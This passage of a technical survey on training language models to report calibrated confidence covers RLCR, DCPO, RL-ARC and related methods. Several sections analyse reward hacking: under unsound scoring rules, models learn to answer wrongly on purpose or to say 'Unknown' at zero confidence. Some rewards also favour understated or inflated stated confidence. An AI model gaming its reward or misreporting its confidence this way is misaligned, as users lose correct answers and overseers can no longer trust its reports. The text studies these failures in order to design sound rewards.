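In other areas of machine learning, predicting uncertainty can improve answers because it changes how strongly each training example affects the model. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use a network that predicts both a value *f*, such as the distance to an object in a photograph, and a variance σ² for the noise in the measured value *y*. The loss for each example is:

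Loss = (*y* − *f*)² ÷ 2σ² + ½ log σ²

Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term of the loss, the squared error divided by twice the variance, but increases the second, half the log of the variance. Suppose a prediction is wrong by 3. With a predicted variance of 1, the loss is 9 ÷ 2 + 0 = 4.5. With a variance of 9, it is 9 ÷ 18 + ½ log 9, or about 1.6. A variance of 100 exaggerates the noise and raises the loss again, to about 2.3. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error.

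A larger predicted variance σ² also reduces how much a training example changes the model's prediction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction *f* is (*f* − *y*) ÷ σ², where *y* is the target. An error of 3 gives a slope of magnitude 3 when the variance is 1, but one third when the variance is 9. For example, if a network has learned to expect large errors on reflective surfaces, measurements of those surfaces distort its other predictions less.

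Learning uncertainty can make a model's predictions more accurate. Suppose two unbiased measurements of the same distance read 10 and 20 metres, with noise variances of 1 and 9. Ordinary squared error weights them equally, so the best fit is 15 metres. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives (10 ÷ 1 + 20 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 9) = 11 metres. Over many such pairs, the equally weighted estimate has a variance of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for the inverse-variance estimate. Kendall and Gal reported that learned noise weights modestly improved depth estimation and the labelling of objects in images.

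Giving noisy examples less weight works only if the network can recognise them from the input. It can also backfire, since a large error may mean that the network hasn't yet learned a difficult but accurate example, and giving that example less weight makes it harder to learn.

The training methods described above do not weight the loss this way. In R-Tuning, predicting "unsure" adds a term to the loss but leaves the loss on the answer unchanged, so certain and uncertain answers of the same length get equal weight. Confidence-supervised fine-tuning computes no loss on the answer, so there is nothing to weight. A language model could in principle use learned weights, because choosing the next token is a classification problem and Kendall and Gal also describe a version for classification. That version adds noise of a learned size to the scores used to compute the class probabilities.

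Whether it would help to give uncertain examples less weight depends on why the model is uncertain. One question that Gekhman and colleagues classify as unknown to the model is where Benedict is located. The only accepted answer is Hubbard County, although several American towns are called Benedict. This label is noisy in Kendall and Gal's sense, so it is reasonable to give it less weight. For most unknown facts, however, the label is correct and the model lacks the knowledge. Giving these facts less weight would reduce the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe, but the model would also learn fewer new facts.

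Gekhman and colleagues' experiments give some idea of the likely benefit of giving uncertain examples less weight, since removing an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Removing unknown facts helped after 50 passes but made almost no difference when training stopped at the best point. Giving less weight to every uncertain example could do harm, because the best training set made up of a single type of fact contained those the base model got right only some of the time. Training on these facts led to 43.6% accuracy on the full test at the best stopping point, compared with 40.5% for training on facts the model always got right.

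## The case for one reward that trains answers and confidence together

R-Tuning and confidence-supervised fine-tuning teach a model to copy confidence labels that researchers worked out from its earlier answers. If training also improves the answers, those labels go out of date. Damani and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which needs no such labels. The model writes an answer and a confidence, a program checks the answer, and a single reward scores both. They claim RLCR matches the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and leaves the model far better calibrated.

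### Why honest confidence earns the most

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. With *y* for the outcome (1 or 0) and *q* for the confidence:

Reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses 0.04.

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. The squared error then averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), by the same algebra that split the Brier score in two. Subtracting this from the average reward for correctness, which is *p*, gives:

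Expected reward = *p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model gets the highest average reward when its stated confidence matches the answer's chance of being right, *p*. That reward is *p*². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model can get a higher average reward from an answer that is more likely to be right. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would give it at most 0.09.

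Under ordinary RLVR the expected reward is *p*, which is also highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so a model that maximised either reward would give the same answers. The proof gives reason to expect that the calibration term won't reduce accuracy, but not that it will improve it. The proof also applies only to a model that fully maximises its reward, and training may stop well short of that.

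RLCR and RLVR could lead to different answers during training because they differ in how much more they reward a right answer than a wrong one. Under RLVR, the difference is always 1. Under RLCR, a right answer at confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*. That difference is only 0.2 at 10% confidence but 1.8 at 90%, so RLCR gives the model less incentive to find the right answer on questions where its confidence is low.

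### Weightings that pay for wrong answers

A small change to the formula can make a wrong answer the better choice. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for the model's best answer, with honest confidence, becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no squared error and earns 0. If the best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, giving it earns −0.12 on average, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. With any weight *k* above 1, a deliberately wrong answer is the better choice when *p* is below (*k* − 1)/*k*.

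This problem is worse with the log score, which penalises a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). If being right also earns a reward of 1, an honest answer earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative for any *p* between 0 and about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness shrinks that range but can't remove it, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

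Damani and colleagues prove more generally that a proper scoring rule can be combined safely with a reward for correctness if, at every confidence level, its penalty for a right answer exceeds its penalty for a wrong one by no more than that reward. For squared error, the excess at stated confidence *q* is (1 − *q*)² − *q*², or 1 − 2*q*. This never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer is enough.

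In an artificial task, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown odds. It then had to predict the next draw, or could answer "−1" with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, the model answered "−1" almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. When trained with the squared error, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

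### Results on HotpotQA

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. The model made 32 attempts at each question, each time writing its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. Damani and colleagues kept both relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one from another third, and removed both from the rest. This gave the model questions with clearly different chances of success. They tested it on 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

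The RLVR model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers appended a request for a numerical confidence score to its answer. They also trained separate classifiers to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The table includes the classifier with the lower ECE.

| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
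| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| *Average of six other datasets* | | | | |
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
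| RLVR, separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy is 0.9 points lower than RLVR's, well within the margin of error of about three points on each figure. RLCR lowers ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Much of this improvement comes from matching average confidence to overall accuracy, since stating 62% confidence for every answer would bring ECE to about zero, with a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score is better, at 0.21, so its confidence carries some information about individual answers.

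The separate classifier does nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. It leaves the RLVR model unchanged, but it is a second model of the same size, so it roughly doubles the compute needed for training and use. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other datasets, where its AUROC is 0.68 against the classifier's 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model can use its reasoning about the answer when estimating confidence, and that its confidence estimates become more robust because they have to keep adjusting as its answers improve.

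RLCR is also 2.3 points more accurate than RLVR on the other datasets, almost entirely because of the two mathematics sets. Its average ECE of 0.21 combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. RLCR got 12% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions right, and the published figures imply a mean confidence between 22% and 46%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it got 91% right with a mean confidence between 61% and 79%. The model adjusts its confidence to a new kind of question, but not by enough. RLVR tends to report near-certainty, which happens to be close to its actual accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so its ECE there is 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR.

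Another comparison shows that most of the calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they prompted the RLVR model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, as expected, since the model writes the analysis after its answer.

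Two other models also had much the same accuracy on HotpotQA with RLCR as with RLVR, and better calibration. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR gave an accuracy of 61.3% and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 61.7% and 0.38 for RLVR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 61.8% with RLCR and 62.7% with RLVR, but the improvement in ECE was smaller, at 0.23 compared with 0.36. On other datasets, neither model repeated the earlier gain in accuracy. With RLCR, OLMo-2 was 1.5 points less accurate and Qwen3-8B was 0.1 points more accurate.

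### Rewarding confidence alone

Other researchers reward only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses a log score, clipped so that the penalty can't become infinite. This kind of reward gives the model no reason to answer correctly, since a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the best possible score.

Damani and colleagues took a model that RLVR had already made accurate and trained it with a calibration-only reward, using squared error in place of the log score. When the reward applied to everything the model wrote, accuracy fell to zero and the model produced empty or trivial answers with no confidence. They then applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence statement, a restriction they credit to the 2025 preprint of *Rewarding Doubt*. This kept accuracy at 62.0% and lowered ECE to 0.08.

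The restricted version still discriminated poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69 for RLCR. It had mostly learned the right average level of confidence. This is the best evidence in the experiments that training answers and confidence together helps in itself, though the comparison isn't perfectly matched. RLCR started from the base model, and Damani and colleagues note that a model already trained with RLVR may vary its outputs less and so be harder to retrain.

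They also tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When that model was later asked to answer every question, it was as accurate as RLCR (62.1%) but had an ECE of 0.31. Because the reward for abstaining is fixed at 0.5, the model learns to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, but gets no practice at telling 60% from 95%.

### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

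For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems from the large Big-Math collection, using only problems with numerical answers so that a program could check them reliably. RLCR's written analyses of these problems tended to be generic, so the researchers trained another version that began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples. Each example contained the base model's own solution followed by an analysis from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, with no confidence number.

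| Trained on Big-Math | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Accuracy on mathematics is again almost the same with RLCR as with RLVR. Without the warm-up, RLCR is clearly worse than the classifier at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The warm-up closes that gap but lowers accuracy on other subjects to nearly nine points below RLVR's. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy falls to 77.6%, compared with 89.3% for RLVR.

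After the warm-up, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. The researchers found this by reading its outputs, having first suspected that the warm-up had made it forget things. They added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put numbers in the final answer if the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Accuracy on subjects other than mathematics rose from 43.8% to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors rather than forgetting. ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

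### When training finds the loophole

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) identify which rewards can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose, which they call confidence reward hacking. They analyse rewards that give *f*(*c*) for a right answer at confidence *c* and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. Greater confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Honest confidence should give the highest expected reward, and a likelier answer should give a higher expected reward than a less likely one.

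If an answer is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* *f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*). For honesty to be best, the slope of this expression must be zero when *c* equals *p*:

*p* *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0

When this holds, the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence *p* changes with *p* at a rate of *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the extra reward for being right at that confidence. Since *f* rises and *g* falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. So if a right answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one, the expected reward never falls as *p* rises.

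RLCR's reward only just passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the squared error were doubled, a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward would fail. RLVR passes easily, but its reward ignores confidence, so a model earns no more for reporting its confidence honestly than for misreporting it.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, with sound and unsound rewards. The table gives its accuracy on the hard problems in Big-Math and on three difficulty levels of a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

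| Reward | Big-Math, hard | HotpotQA variant, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 31.2% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, squared error doubled | 31.9% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log score | 27.5% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The log score alone also reduced accuracy to practically zero on every dataset. Rewards that combined correctness with too strong a penalty reduced accuracy more on harder questions. With the squared error doubled, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions in the HotpotQA variant, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, since giving up earns more reward on average only when the chance of success is below 50%. When correctness is combined with the log score, that threshold rises to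 about 65%, and the model lost more right answers at every difficulty level.

A developer could easily miss such a fault. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, where the model answers about two thirds of the questions correctly, both of these rewards lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both reduced accuracy to zero. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

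However, an unsound reward doesn't always cause hacking. Damani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter base model on a similar version of HotpotQA with the log score, and it reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA with an ECE of 0.07. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that appears in a model's attempts, so an instruction-tuned model that occasionally writes "Unknown" may find the loophole sooner than a base model. Neither group tested this explanation.

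Limiting the log score can make it safe in practice. Tan and colleagues divided it by ln 202, or about 5.3, which leaves the loophole open only for answers with roughly a 1% chance or less of being correct. With this change, accuracy on every dataset stayed close to what training with the correctness-only reward achieved.

### Accuracy losses under sound rewards

Sound rewards mostly kept accuracy close to the level reached with a correctness-only reward, as Tan and colleagues expected. The exception was DeepMath, where several rewards that no model could exploit still produced fewer right answers. Two of the rewards in the table below penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. The second column, calculated from the reward formulas, shows how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one when the model states 40% confidence, which is roughly its success rate on these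 problems.

| Reward | Extra reward for being right at 40% | DeepMath, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| RLCR's reward | 0.80 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.65 | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.51 | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

RLCR's reward lowers accuracy by about two points, and the Brier-log hybrid lowers it by 13 to 20. The losses grow as the extra reward for being right shrinks. This may be because a weaker incentive to answer correctly slows learning on hard problems, especially since Tan and colleagues didn't rescale each group's rewards to a common spread. They don't test this explanation, and a handful of training runs on one model can't establish it. The results do show that a reward can have the right optimum and still be poor at training a model to reach it. Ma and colleagues go further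 and argue that the training signals for accuracy and calibration conflict.

The reward also affected whether the remaining calibration error was overconfidence or underconfidence. Training on correctness alone left the 3-billion-parameter model heavily overconfident on Big-Math, while RLCR's reward and the Brier-log hybrid left it well calibrated. Across datasets and models, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less of it. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format.

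### Threshold scoring

Kalai and colleagues propose tests that penalise wrong answers, so that a model scores better on average by declining to answer when its confidence is below a threshold *t*. This requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for each wrong answer.

RLCR looks quite different, since its model always answers and never sees a threshold. Tan and colleagues, building on work by two other groups, show that the two approaches belong to one family. Imagine that a model states 60% confidence and a grader enters its answer in many such tests, each with a different threshold. The answer counts as an attempt in every test with a threshold below 60%, and as "I don't know" in the others. If *w*(*t*) is the weight given to the test with threshold *t*, the average score at confidence *c* is:

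Right answer: *f*(*c*) = ∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) d*t*

Wrong answer: *g*(*c*) = −∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*

Every reward of this form meets their conditions, as long as the weights are never negative and the integrals are finite. Conversely, any reward that meets the conditions has this form, apart from constants added to *f* and *g*.

With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), the integrals come to 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward. RLCR is therefore equivalent to taking all of these tests at once, with more weight on the lenient ones. Equal weights give *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid penalises overconfidence so heavily because it gives more weight than RLCR does to tests in which an error loses 10 or 100 points. A developer could in principle choose weights to suit how serious mistakes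 are in a particular use, but the DeepMath results suggest that weights favouring strict tests may slow learning.

### Voting with confidence

Even if RLCR doesn't improve individual answers, the confidence it trains a model to state can improve the choice among several answers to the same question. A plain majority vote, like the one in Vanilla-C, counts every attempt equally, while a confidence-weighted vote counts each attempt in proportion to its stated confidence. If three attempts end in "1912" with confidences of 20%, 30% and 20%, and two end in "1921" with 80% and 70%, a plain vote chooses 1912, but a weighted vote chooses 1921 by 1.5 to 0.7.

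Damani and colleagues tested this with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA and averaged the results over all seven datasets. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain vote, choosing the most confident answer, or either of two methods that used the probability the model gave to its own text.

This gain depends on the model giving right answers higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. They credit good calibration, but calibration in the strict sense has little to do with it. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration without changing the winner of any vote. If the model stated the same confidence for every attempt at a question, the weighted vote would be a plain vote, even if that confidence matched its success rate.

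Another measurement suggests that RLCR's confidence depends partly on the particular solution, as well as on the difficulty of the question. The researchers sampled 16 complete solutions to each question and, separately, 16 analyses of a single solution. Confidence varied more across the different solutions than across analyses of the same one. R-Tuning's "sure", by contrast, seemed to depend mostly on the question.

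The sum of RLCR's confidences in competing answers was about 100% on HotpotQA but still exceeded 100% on other datasets, though by less than RLVR's. Averaging the confidence over several analyses of one answer lowered the Brier score only modestly.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR then rewards it for being confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second number, its confidence that the reasoning is correct. They keep RLCR's reward and subtract a further penalty. With *a* for confidence in the answer, *r* for confidence in the reasoning, and two adjustable weights:

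Penalty if the answer is right = λ₁(*a* − *r*)²

Penalty if the answer is wrong = λ₂*r*²

When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its two confidences disagree. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for being confident in its reasoning. No one checks the reasoning itself during training.

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math, including a Llama model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

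| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

These runs also test RLCR independently, and the results are less favourable than the original ones. RLCR again greatly improves calibration, but it loses two points of accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and more than seven on the Llama model, compared with 0.2 in the original mathematics experiment. The original experiment used different tests. Two of the six used here are competition exams with 30 problems each, so one problem moves the average by more than half a point, but the loss on the Llama model is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

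RL-ARC recovers most of the lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and over half of it on the Llama model, and it has the lowest ECE in every row. On six tests outside mathematics, it lowers ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama, and is about one point more accurate than RLCR.

In theory, however, the extra penalty rewards the model for understating its confidence. If both weights equal λ, the expected reward is highest when the model states an answer confidence of *p*/(1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)), which is always below *p*. With λ = 1, the best confidence for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct is 40%. RL-ARC's reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and some of its advantage over RLCR may come from lowering the confidence of a model that was still overconfident. The results for Qwen2.5-7B outside mathematics fit this explanation,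 because ECE improved while AUROC stayed at 0.54. But for Qwen3-8B, AUROC also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics.

Lee and Lee also tested each penalty alone on Qwen2.5-7B. Outside mathematics, the improvement in ECE came from the penalty on wrong answers, which lowered it to 0.15. The penalty on right answers left ECE at about RLCR's level but gave the highest accuracy of the four versions, 47.5% compared with 46.0% for RLCR.

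### Training a model to give several answers

RLCR trains a model to give one answer and one probability, so when the model is 40% confident in its answer, its output doesn't show how the other 60% is divided among other answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With only one answer, this is the same as RLCR's reward.

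They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time on three datasets. Each DDXPlus question describes a patient, and several plausible diagnoses count as correct. MBPP consists of short programming tasks that can have more than one correct solution. The third dataset was HotpotQA with one or both relevant paragraphs missing. For comparison, they sampled three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. Coverage in the table measures how many correct answers each set of three contains.

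| RLCR, one answer → three answers | Coverage | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA variant | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 518 → 251 |

The sets contain more right answers. They also take far fewer tokens, because the model reasons once instead of three times. On DDXPlus, though, the answer the model lists first is right much less often, so someone who wants a single diagnosis would do better with ordinary RLCR.

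The confidence reward didn't cause the jump in accuracy from 27% to 48% on MBPP. A model trained to give three programs without confidence estimates scored 49%, against 29% for ordinary RLVR. Even the untrained model scored 34% to 37% when asked for three programs, so the single-answer models were a weak baseline on this task.

On the HotpotQA variant, calibration of the top answer got much worse. Puri and colleagues found that the model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 100%, although the three included the right answer less than 30% of the time. Leaving most of the probability unassigned would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to do this during training.

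## The case for training confidence separately from answers

Training answers and confidence with one reward barely reduced accuracy in some experiments but lowered it by several points in others. Ma and colleagues argue that such losses are to be expected, because raising accuracy conflicts with lowering calibration error when a model is overconfident. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO, ICML 2026), trains one model on both goals but keeps the two rewards apart. Other researchers separate the two further by teaching a model to judge answers it has already given.

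### Overconfidence from rewarding correctness alone

Under RLVR, a model's average reward on a question is the total probability it gives to correct solutions. Ma and colleagues treat choosing these probabilities as a linear programme, whose best value can always be found at a corner of the permitted region. Each corner here is a model that always writes the same solution. They conclude that training drives the model towards a single correct solution. Because the model's probabilities change smoothly from one question to the next while correctness can change abruptly, the model will be just as certain on similar questions where that solution is wrong.

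The proof does not fully support the conclusion. The paper's appendix shows that a model also earns the maximum reward when it divides its probability among a hundred correct solutions, so the reward allows concentration without requiring it. If RLVR does concentrate probability, the cause must be in the training process, for instance that it reinforces whichever correct solutions the model happens to sample most often.

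Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding only correctness, and measured its confidence from token probabilities on AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. (Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. The original model's responses average about 1,030 tokens, so a product of 0.88 would require nearly every token to have a probability of about 0.9999. The figures are more likely averages per token.)

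Over five mathematics tests, however, ECE fell during this training, from 0.311 to 0.248 with token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 with written confidence, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also report an error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 with written confidence. Under their printed formula it could never exceed ECE, but it often does, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. On this evidence, whether RLVR made the model more overconfident depends on the measure. It did make the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 with token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 with written confidence.

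### The gradient argument

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's weights raises a score fastest. Ma and colleagues compare the gradients for accuracy and calibration. If their inner product is negative, a small step along either gradient improves that score and worsens the other.

Take a single question. Let *R* be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let *φ* be the confidence that goes with the solution. Averaging over all the solutions the model might write gives its accuracy *r* and its mean confidence *c*. A calibration loss ℓ(*c*, *r*) penalises the gap between the two. Ma and colleagues derive:

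inner product = −(∂ℓ/∂*c*) × Cov(*R*, *φ*)

The first factor, ∂ℓ/∂*c*, is the rate at which the loss grows with mean confidence, and it is positive for an overconfident model. The covariance is positive if right solutions tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The inner product is then negative, which is the conflict they describe. (The inner product weighs changes by their effect on the model's output probabilities, and the formula is exact only for a model that can set the probability of each solution freely.)

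The formula is based on two ways an overconfident model can lower its mean confidence. It can write the same solutions and state lower confidence in them, which doesn't change its accuracy, or it can write fewer of the solutions in which it states high confidence. The second way lowers accuracy if those solutions are right more often than the rest.

However, the derivation treats the accuracy target as fixed. In the appendix, Ma and colleagues include the model's own accuracy in the calibration objective, but they account only for the change in confidence when they differentiate it. They cite a third assumption at this step, although the proposition lists only two.

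The sign changes if accuracy can move inside the loss as well. Ma and colleagues do not make the following calculation. With the squared loss (*c* − *r*)², the full gradient gives:

inner product = −2(*c* − *r*) × (Cov(*R*, *φ*) − Var(*R*))

Because *R* is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals Var(*R*) multiplied by the difference between mean confidence in right solutions and mean confidence in wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance. They are equal only if the model always gives right solutions 100% confidence and wrong ones 0%, or if it always or never solves the problem. Otherwise, for an overconfident model, the bracket is negative and the inner product is positive, so a step that raises accuracy also improves calibration.

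Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, with a mean confidence of 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its overall confidence is 84%, which is 44 points too high. If it learns to solve the problem half the time, its overall confidence rises to 85% and the gap shrinks to 35 points. The printed derivation compares the new confidence with the old accuracy of 40%, which would make the gap seem to grow to 45 points.

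The target is fixed in one kind of training, where the reward compares confidence with the success rate of a group of attempts and applies to the whole response. RLCR's penalty, by contrast, compares each answer's confidence with that answer's own outcome. This strengthens the model's incentive to be right when its confidence is above 50% and weakens it only when its confidence is lower. Any conflict between calibration and accuracy therefore arises on hard problems where the model already has doubts. This is more consistent with the accuracy losses on DeepMath than with a theory about overconfident models.

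Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward favours the answer most likely to be correct, but their theorem applies to a model that has fully maximised the reward. It doesn't refute Ma and colleagues' gradient argument, which is about the direction of a single training step. Accuracy and calibration can still interfere with each other during training, even if the fully trained model would achieve both.

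Training confidence and answers together could cause interference even when the two goals don't conflict. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and, in the form that Ma and colleagues describe, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, four with 90% confidence and four with 95%. A reward for correctness alone would be the same for all eight and would provide no training signal. RLCR's reward is 0.9900 for the first four and 0.9975 for the rest. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation turns these into −1 and +1. Training then discourages every token of four correct solutions as strongly as it would discourage four wrong solutions in a group where the other four were right. These effects may cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to what the model learns about solving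 problems.

### Separate rewards in DCPO

DCPO removes this noise by splitting each response at a marker. The reasoning and the final answer come before the marker, and a confidence between 0 and 1 comes after it. The first part receives the usual RLVR reward. The reward for the second part is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. DCPO compares each reward only with rewards of the same kind in the group, and uses a mask to apply it only to the tokens of its own part.

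The confidence target for each attempt is halfway between the group's success rate and that attempt's own outcome. If three of eight attempts are right, the target is 69% for the right ones and 19% for the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues include the success rate because it is a steadier signal than a single outcome. They include the individual outcome because the model could not learn to tell its right solutions from its wrong ones if they all had the same target.

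Masking stops the confidence reward from directly encouraging or discouraging the words of a solution. But the same weights produce both the solution and the stated confidence, so what the model learns about confidence can still change how it reasons.

The confidence reward also has a flaw, because absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time but can't tell which attempts succeed, the target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. Stating the honest 60% gives an average distance from the target of 0.24, while stating 80% gives only 0.20. On a problem with a 40% success rate, the model does best by stating 20%. Ma and colleagues prove that decoupled training leads to honest confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, which their reward isn't. Squared distance would remove this problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026),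 in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove that with the same mixed target, any strictly proper loss is lowest for each question at the true success rate.

### DCPO's results and the RLCR baseline

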